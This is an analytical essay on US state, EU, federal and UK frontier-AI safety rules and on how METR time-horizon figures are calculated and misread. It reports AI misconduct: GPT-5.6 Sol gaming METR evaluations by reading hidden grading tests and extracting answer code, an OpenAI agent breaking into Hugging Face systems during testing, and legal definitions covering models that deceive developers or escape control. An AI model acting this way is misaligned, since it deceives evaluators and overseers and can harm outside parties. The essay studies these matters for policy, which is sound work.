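In all three states, a developer has to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are small. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about an hour. The laws also don't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether releasing a model without a promised safeguard is one violation or a new one every day. For now, the main deterrent is probably the publicity of a case.

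Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Such an audit could catch lapses like the late and incomplete tests that Anthropic admitted to in 2024. But the auditor judges whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework, so a badly placed threshold would pass the audit if the developer had applied it faithfully.

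### What counts as catastrophic

The three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
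- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This risk threshold is incomplete because it specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. Suppose one model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion incident and another has a 40% chance of causing a $900 million one. The expected damage is $20 million a year for the first and $360 million for the second. Only the first can count as a catastrophic risk, and only if a court considers 1% "material".

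The definition also leaves out much of the harm researchers have modelled. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios and the $68 billion estimate by Anterola and colleagues mostly concern people who use AI to commit more crimes, or more successful ones. A gang that directs a model step by step through an attack seems to fall outside the cyber clause, because humans are overseeing the model. Ten thousand frauds of $200,000 each add up to $2 billion, but they aren't a single incident. A developer could therefore truthfully report no catastrophic cyber risk from a model that greatly increases ordinary cybercrime.

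The statutes are fairly clear, however, on the disputed question of baselines. They exclude information that people could get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", their term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer can point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a rival's chatbot. This resembles Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI. The statutes' baseline applies only to the definition, though. If a developer's own framework lets it weaken safeguards after a rival does, as OpenAI's did in 2025, the developer can do so and still comply with its framework.

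Incident reports depend on similarly narrow definitions. A critical safety incident in California is one of four things: access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model breaks into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer has to report it only if someone is hurt, the losses exceed $1 billion, or the model also deceived the developer in that way. California's reporting duty would therefore not cover many AI near misses. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

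### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and its Code of Practice describes one accepted way to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission that it complies by other means. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer must define tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

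Under the Code, as in the American states, the developer chooses the thresholds. But the Code requires the developer to give a regulator its reasons for accepting the remaining risk, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of its approach. The Code therefore comes closer to the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend, setting a limit on risk before setting capability thresholds. However, it gives no number for acceptable risk, so two developers could justify very different amounts.

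*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the think tank CSIS, finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state. The EU's rules extend to large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure. Its penalties are also much larger. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million.

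### When a promise becomes enforceable

While a framework is voluntary, the company that wrote it decides what it means. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer does this. Once a law requires the company to follow its framework, an attorney general can dispute how the company interprets words such as "significant" and "sufficient", and a judge can reject that interpretation.

Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of expert red-teaming before each release and completes 180, while another promises "appropriate testing" and completes 20. The first has broken its framework and may owe a penalty, but the second has probably complied despite doing a ninth of the work. Company lawyers will notice that the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to remove the number of hours from the framework.

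An earlier draft of SB 53 would have limited this by requiring developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). It would also have required independent audits from 2030. The legislature dropped both requirements before passing the bill. New York's phrase "in detail" partly restores the first requirement, and a regulator with the power to write rules could strengthen it.

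It is hard to tell whether companies have already begun to write less into their frameworks. Anthropic loosened its commitments in version 3 of its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave other plausible reasons for the changes, but a company worried about penalties might well have made the same ones. The timing is a reason to watch how other developers next revise their frameworks.

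The law's rule on revisions is also weak. A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It therefore seems able to raise a threshold, release a model under the new wording and explain the change almost a month later. Still, the voluntary system did not guarantee that a company would give any public reason for such a change.

Supporters of these laws can reply that detailed rules would be worse. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a particular benchmark into a statute, since models may reach the top score within a year, but a weaker one against requiring developers to be specific, because they can describe their own tests precisely and update them as often as they like.

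### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

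OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to the model's safety report, which OpenAI cited, the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI didn't think the model had this ability. The same report describes the model as able to take on long-running tasks. This makes OpenAI's reply less convincing but doesn't refute it, because a person can steer the model during such a task.

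The ambiguity matters more than which reading is correct. OpenAI wrote the sentence and clarified its meaning in the safety report for the model in dispute. In contract cases, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, but nobody knows whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. It is also unclear whether such a clarification counts as a material change, which would require its own published justification.

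If a court did find that OpenAI had broken its framework, good faith might not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. A developer that honestly misunderstood its own framework could therefore be penalised for breaking it, even if its statements about the framework were excused.

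The case also shows how enforcement could discourage caution. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold, but rated it High because it couldn't rule this out. When such a rating carries legal duties, a developer that admits its uncertainty takes on more legal risk than one that hides it, which strengthens the incentive to conclude that a model falls just short. Legislators could reduce this incentive by treating a precautionary rating more leniently than a failure to test.

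### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since taken action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in rather than over GPT-5.3-Codex. On 4 August, attorneys general from several states wrote to the company. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI had tested an agent's hacking ability without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, in an environment that should have had no internet access. They said the company's failure to ensure safety posed an "imminent risk of substantial harm" to their states.

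Bonta opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). In mid-November he sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance, a long-established legal claim against conduct that harms the community at large.

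No court has ruled on these allegations. The suit also isn't proof that SB 53 works, because a state can sue over deception or a public nuisance without any law on AI, and neither claim requires a judge to decide whether a company set its capability threshold at the right level. SB 53 may still help indirectly, because a published framework gives prosecutors a written standard to compare with what the company did, and the law requires developers to keep the unredacted versions for five years.

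OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the break-in, it argued that the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thinks the proposal could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. A stricter law could do that and still make the public safer, so legislators should judge the proposal by what it would require rather than by OpenAI's motives.

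### Carnegie's advice to California

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is the fullest guide to making these laws work. It explains SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. If governments act too early, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can verify. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules.

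The report identifies three things that California still has to do:

- strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies' claims;
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for AI that automates AI research, which could lead to very rapid progress.

It also treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

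These recommendations address gaps in the law. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, since it doesn't give any state agency the power to test a model, and the legislature removed the audit requirement. The subpoena to OpenAI shows that prosecutors can obtain internal evidence after something has gone wrong, but a verification system should find problems earlier. The third recommendation became more urgent on the day the report came out, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up research. The legal definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention such acceleration, which would count only if it led to one of the three listed kinds of conduct, such as a model escaping control.

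The report's list of contributors shows how few people specialise in this work. Since contributing, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. This makes it harder to find verifiers who are independent of both the companies and the state, though it doesn't discredit the report's advice.

### Executive Order 14409

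Under the federal approach, the government sets the threshold instead of the developer. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, after the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview raised concern about AI hacking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order directs a small group of national security officials to build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

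The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. The order does not publicly define a covered model or give criteria for choosing trusted partners.

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the detailed framework was finished but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the government still hadn't published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unpublished in mid-October, and that it was unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

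The framework is voluntary, but Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. A voluntary scheme can work like a licence if developers are afraid to release a model without taking part. The government also has other ways to restrict developers. CSIS notes that on 12 June the government used an export control directive to block people who aren't US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Developers would probably consider that when deciding whether to hand over their next model.

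Even if every developer takes part, a decision that a model isn't covered would be easy to misapply. It would mean only that the model fell below one cyber threshold, at one time, with the tools the testers used. It would provide no evidence about biological weapons or loss of control. A company that advertised such a model as cleared by the government would be applying a cyber test result to risks the test didn't measure.

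### The argument over secrecy

There are good security reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. The most realistic tasks use unfixed software flaws, and publishing them would help criminals. The tasks might also reveal how American intelligence agencies break into foreign systems, or which defences they consider weak. Secrecy also protects the benchmark's accuracy. If the questions were public, the answers might end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI suspected with Astra, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold.

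These arguments apply to the questions, but much less to the rest of the framework. Medical boards keep their exam questions secret but publish the syllabus and the pass mark. The government could similarly publish the ability it is testing for, the number of attempts and amount of computation each model gets, and what happens after a model crosses the threshold. A developer could then predict whether its next model would be covered. An adversary might learn a little about what the government fears, but companies already publish cyber thresholds of this kind.

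The main problem with secrecy is that outsiders can't check the assumptions. For example, if the classified benchmark allows only ten tries, it will often miss models that succeed one time in ten, and nobody outside the government can find out how many tries it allows. The benchmark could also be so easy that most new models pass it, which would delay harmless releases and leave testers less time for the dangerous ones.

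The Federation of American Scientists objects to having the same body set the standards and judge models against them, because that leaves no outside party with the right expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The government already uses a similar arrangement to approve cloud services. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

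This proposal is a clear improvement because it would add a second opinion while keeping the test questions secret. But the centres aren't fully independent, since they work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA is part of that department. They would be well placed to notice a faulty test or a miscounted result, but would find it harder to argue in public that the threshold itself is too high. That argument would require someone to publish at least a description of the threshold.

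### Britain's call to define acceptable risk

The existing arrangements place these decisions with very different people:

| Arrangement | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Who sets the capability threshold | Who can check the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | The developer, since the laws define the size of harm but not its likelihood | The developer | The attorney general, and in Illinois an auditor who checks compliance |
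| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with reasons | The developer | The European Commission |
| Executive Order 14409 | No public answer | National security officials, including the NSA director | Nobody outside the government |

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee argues that the government must ultimately define these, informed by research and accountable to Parliament.

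The UK has the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, but no law on frontier AI. The committee points out that the institute isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. It has no guaranteed access to models before release, and companies don't have to act when the institute judges a model to be riskier than they do. The committee therefore calls for legal powers to examine models and to restrict or stop their release, independent verification of safety claims, and mandatory incident reports.

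The committee is right about who should decide how many deaths a society will risk in exchange for better medicine or faster growth. This isn't a technical question, and neither an AI company nor an intelligence agency has a mandate to answer it. British regulators already publish limits on the risk of death from nuclear plants, so a public limit for AI would have a precedent.

A limit is only useful if someone can tell whether a model exceeds it. Suppose Parliament required the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic to stay below 0.1%. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the most optimistic quarter of forecasters initially put the risk far below that limit, while the most pessimistic quarter put it at ten or more times the limit. A law that defines acceptable risk would therefore also have to specify who makes the estimate and which part of the range counts. Using the median could allow a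 model that many experts thought far too dangerous, while using the upper end could let a few pessimistic forecasters block almost any model.

The UK would also have trouble enforcing a limit alone, because most leading models come from US and Chinese companies. Parliament could control what those companies offer in Britain, but not what they train or use internally elsewhere. The committee has asked for evidence on how the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

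## How measures of AI progress are read and misread

Anyone who writes a threshold into law also has to guess how soon models will reach it. Many such forecasts build on METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by how long humans need for the tasks it can complete. An easily quoted claim such as "AI can now do five-hour tasks" leaves out the kind of task, the success rate and the error range.

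### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.
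3. It runs the model on each task several times and checks the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the 50% time horizon.

The curve is a logistic one, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(h/t)))

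Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and s is the slope, which determines how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so 0.6 × log₂(h/t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 halvings shorter than 16 hours. That is about a fifth of the length, or 3.2 hours. The same curve gives these success rates:

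| Length of task for a human | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |

A model with a "16-hour time horizon", meaning 50% success on 16-hour tasks, would still fail one in five tasks that take a person about three hours. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be wider for real models. METR's standard analysis gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only a little over one hour at 80%.

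### Common misreadings

In December 2025 METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. People could easily draw several wrong conclusions from that figure, and METR has answered most of them:

| Misreading | What METR says |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for almost five hours | The figure is how long the task takes a human. A model that succeeds is usually several times faster |
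| It can do any task that takes a person under five hours | It has about a 50% chance at five hours, on tasks like those in METR's set |
| It can do more than half of an eight-hour job | The tasks are self-contained, while most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't grade |
| The horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, give or take a little | The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
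| The horizon is similar in other fields | Horizons in different fields differ by orders of magnitude |

The 50% in a time horizon is an average across tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer therefore can't assume that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing a particular two-hour task, or that a second try will help.

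The human times in METR's task set also come from people who had never seen the project before. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the code might need much less time. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

A researcher who co-wrote the paper introducing the measure, writing for METR, adds that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. On the curve above, a model with a 16-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of about 11 minutes. Even that figure would be unreliable, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates. To estimate a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, nearly all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and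 every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

Time horizons differ greatly between fields. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have a horizon of about three to seven minutes on those tasks. One estimate puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. An official can learn almost nothing from the software figure about whether AI can run laboratory equipment, for example.

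### How much the analysis changes the number

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. This moved Opus 4.5's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models hadn't changed.

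The new tasks also soon became too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software engineering tasks among them that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of these at least some of the time. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model fails so few tasks, the data hardly determine the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

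Reasonable changes to the analysis then make a large difference:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

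In the second row, the horizon falls by a quarter even though the model is credited with more successes than it had. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few careless failures on those tasks force METR's software to fit a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon is shorter.

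The adjustment for errors in the human times is rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With errors this large, tasks often rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated them, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. But METR can't rule out a correction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

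Another correction would raise METR's time horizons rather than lower them. METR leaves out human attempts that failed, because people often gave up for unrelated reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%, since an unsuccessful six-hour attempt suggests that the task takes more than six hours. So it isn't clear whether METR's figures are too high or too low.

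If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above eight hours, Opus 4.6 would be well over the threshold by the standard analysis but under it if only the private tasks were used. METR considers both analyses reasonable, so a developer could choose the one that suited it without saying anything false.

The problem is worse for stronger models. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that were eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. A figure such as "16 hours or more" for a model like this mostly means that METR had too few hard tasks to measure it.

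### Why the trend is more reliable than any single figure

The METR author defends the time-horizon measure mainly as a way to estimate how fast AI is improving. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in one of them has little effect on the estimated rate. At one doubling every 196 days, horizons doubled about eleven times from 2019 to 2025. If METR had measured the last model at twice its true horizon, the trend would include one doubling too many, an error of about 9%. It also makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

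ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but individual horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between two people. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

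The defence is weaker for recent trends. At the pace since 2024, horizons double about four times a year, so a twofold error in the newest model's horizon would be a quarter of a year's growth. METR acknowledges that it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have no measured human times. The choice of period and task set also matters a great deal:

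| Period | Doubling time, 2025 task set | Doubling time, January 2026 task set | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The top row is only a partial comparison, because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. Still, forecasts based on the two rows give very different dates. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. From there, reaching 167 hours, or one month of work, would take about two years at the long-run rate and 11 months at the rate since 2024.

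News reports often give a single doubling time without the period it covers. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. The original chart's trend from 2019 was a doubling every seven months, and four months roughly matches the trend since 2023.

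Coast FM also wrote that, according to METR, AI is getting "twice as good" every seven months. But a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as good in any general sense. On the curve from the worked example, doubling the horizon from 8 to 16 hours raises the success rate from 35% to 50% on a 16-hour task and from 86% to 92% on a one-hour task. METR warns that a doubled horizon doesn't double how much work people can automate. Even if a model needs help half as often, the remaining failures are probably more complicated and take longer to fix.

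Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fast doublings within the easier range could look like a sudden acceleration in ability.

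Lewis (2026) takes this objection further in *General capability*. Saying that AI is improving exponentially, or that one release was a big leap, requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. If that is right, an exponential trend in time horizons describes only the lengths of certain tasks that models can complete. It can still help predict when models will do longer tasks of the same kind, which is how METR uses it, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is growing at the same rate.

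### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026, with tasks that should take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes a warning that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

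Faisal's headline leaves out the success rate. If the week refers to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the slope is the same as in the worked example, the 80% horizon is about eight hours, or one working day.

For the update, METR also tested the models on work that requires judgement, and they did much worse. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, however. According to Newsroom America, METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

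Developers can train a model by trial and error on any task that a computer can grade, and METR's longer-running tasks are all of this kind. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may not be general. METR had earlier found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

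Data from inside the companies show a similar gap. OpenAI reported that its models perform worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time and found that extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

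These ratios are a good reason not to read a METR horizon as the length of job a company can hand to a model, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from the models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. The rest could come from the difference between tidy tasks and real ones, which METR had already described.

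The concept of a time horizon may also not apply well to longer tasks. Cotra points out that people usually split a month-long software project into pieces, which several people can work on at once. If a model can do every piece, and other models can manage how the work is divided, the model may be able to do the project even though its horizon is much shorter than a month. METR excludes the most obvious cases, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. But it has no clear rule for a three-year project in which a person would get regular feedback from a manager.

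Forecasts can change quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March it was more than 100 hours. The November result of about a working week falls between the two, but METR used different tasks to get it, so it doesn't show which guess was better.

### Use in policy and company assessments

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a policy explainer, calls the METR chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. The report's 2026 edition includes a general warning about new domains, which covers the chart's limitation to certain fields of work. A reader who wants to compare two models or set a date for a policy also needs the confidence interval around each model's time horizon and the period used to calculate the trend.

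OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and METR began to measure the model's time horizon (METR, 2026). The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one case, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

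Counting such runs as failures can greatly lower a horizon. In the worked example, a fall in the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 35% would halve the horizon to eight hours if the slope stayed the same. But a model that finds a way to read the hidden tests has also shown an ability that matters for safety, so a lower horizon wouldn't make it less worrying. Quoting a single horizon for Sol without saying how cheating was counted leaves out the main finding. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to review and approve its summary, so the summary may not be fully independent.

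A company can't tell from a model's time horizon alone whether it has crossed a threshold such as Anthropic's, because the horizon measures what a model can do alone, while the threshold concerns how much faster research goes. To estimate that speedup from a horizon, METR's author says, someone would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the results and doing the remaining work by hand. METR has tried to measure AI's effect on working time directly, with mixed success.

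### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced programmers working on open-source projects. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

This is compatible with the time horizons of leading models of that period, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which were about one to two hours. A time horizon compares a model with someone who doesn't know the project well, whereas these programmers knew theirs well. A model can therefore finish many one-hour tasks in a test and still take up more of an expert's time in prompting and correction than it saves.

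The 19% described the tools of early 2025, and METR started a second trial that August. In its report on the results, METR (2026) calls them an unreliable signal:

| Group | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | Experienced open-source programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
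| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some refused to take part in METR's study, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

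Programmers can lower the measured benefit of AI by keeping some tasks out of a trial. In a hypothetical case, AI saves 10% of the time on eight tasks and 60% on two others of the same length, so the average saving is 20%. If the programmer keeps the last two out of the trial, METR measures only 10%. METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though it can't say by how much.

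Citing the 19% slowdown as evidence that AI slows programmers down today is a mistake, because the tools have changed and METR no longer believes it does. The 18% time saving doesn't prove a speed-up either, because its confidence interval includes zero. The programmers' own impressions can't settle the question, because the first trial showed how unreliable they can be. Governments that want a current figure would have to fund a different kind of trial, perhaps a short one with higher pay and fixed tasks.

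### AI 2027 and its changing dates

*AI 2027* is a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI automates AI research and progress then becomes much faster. The group also maintains a timelines model that projects future time horizons. METR's author warns that the model's results depend heavily on a single assumption about how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon will be than the one before. Changing that assumption can move the arrival of the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

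A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the best horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings would bring it to about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work:

| Assumption (invented) | Time for the first 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 10.8 months | 26 months |
| Each takes the same time | 12 months | 40 months |
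| Each takes 10% more time than the last | 13.2 months | 64 months |

After three doublings, the three cases are only about a month apart, a gap too small to detect given the uncertainty in METR's horizon estimates. After ten, they are more than three years apart. In the fastest case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the date when the steady trend reaches a horizon of eight years of work.

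An AI that could do everything people can do would presumably handle tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite, so growth should speed up at some point. But METR's author notes that there is little data on how sharply it will speed up. A forecast date from such a model depends mainly on how sharp a speed-up the modeler chose, and an official who hears only the date can't know this.

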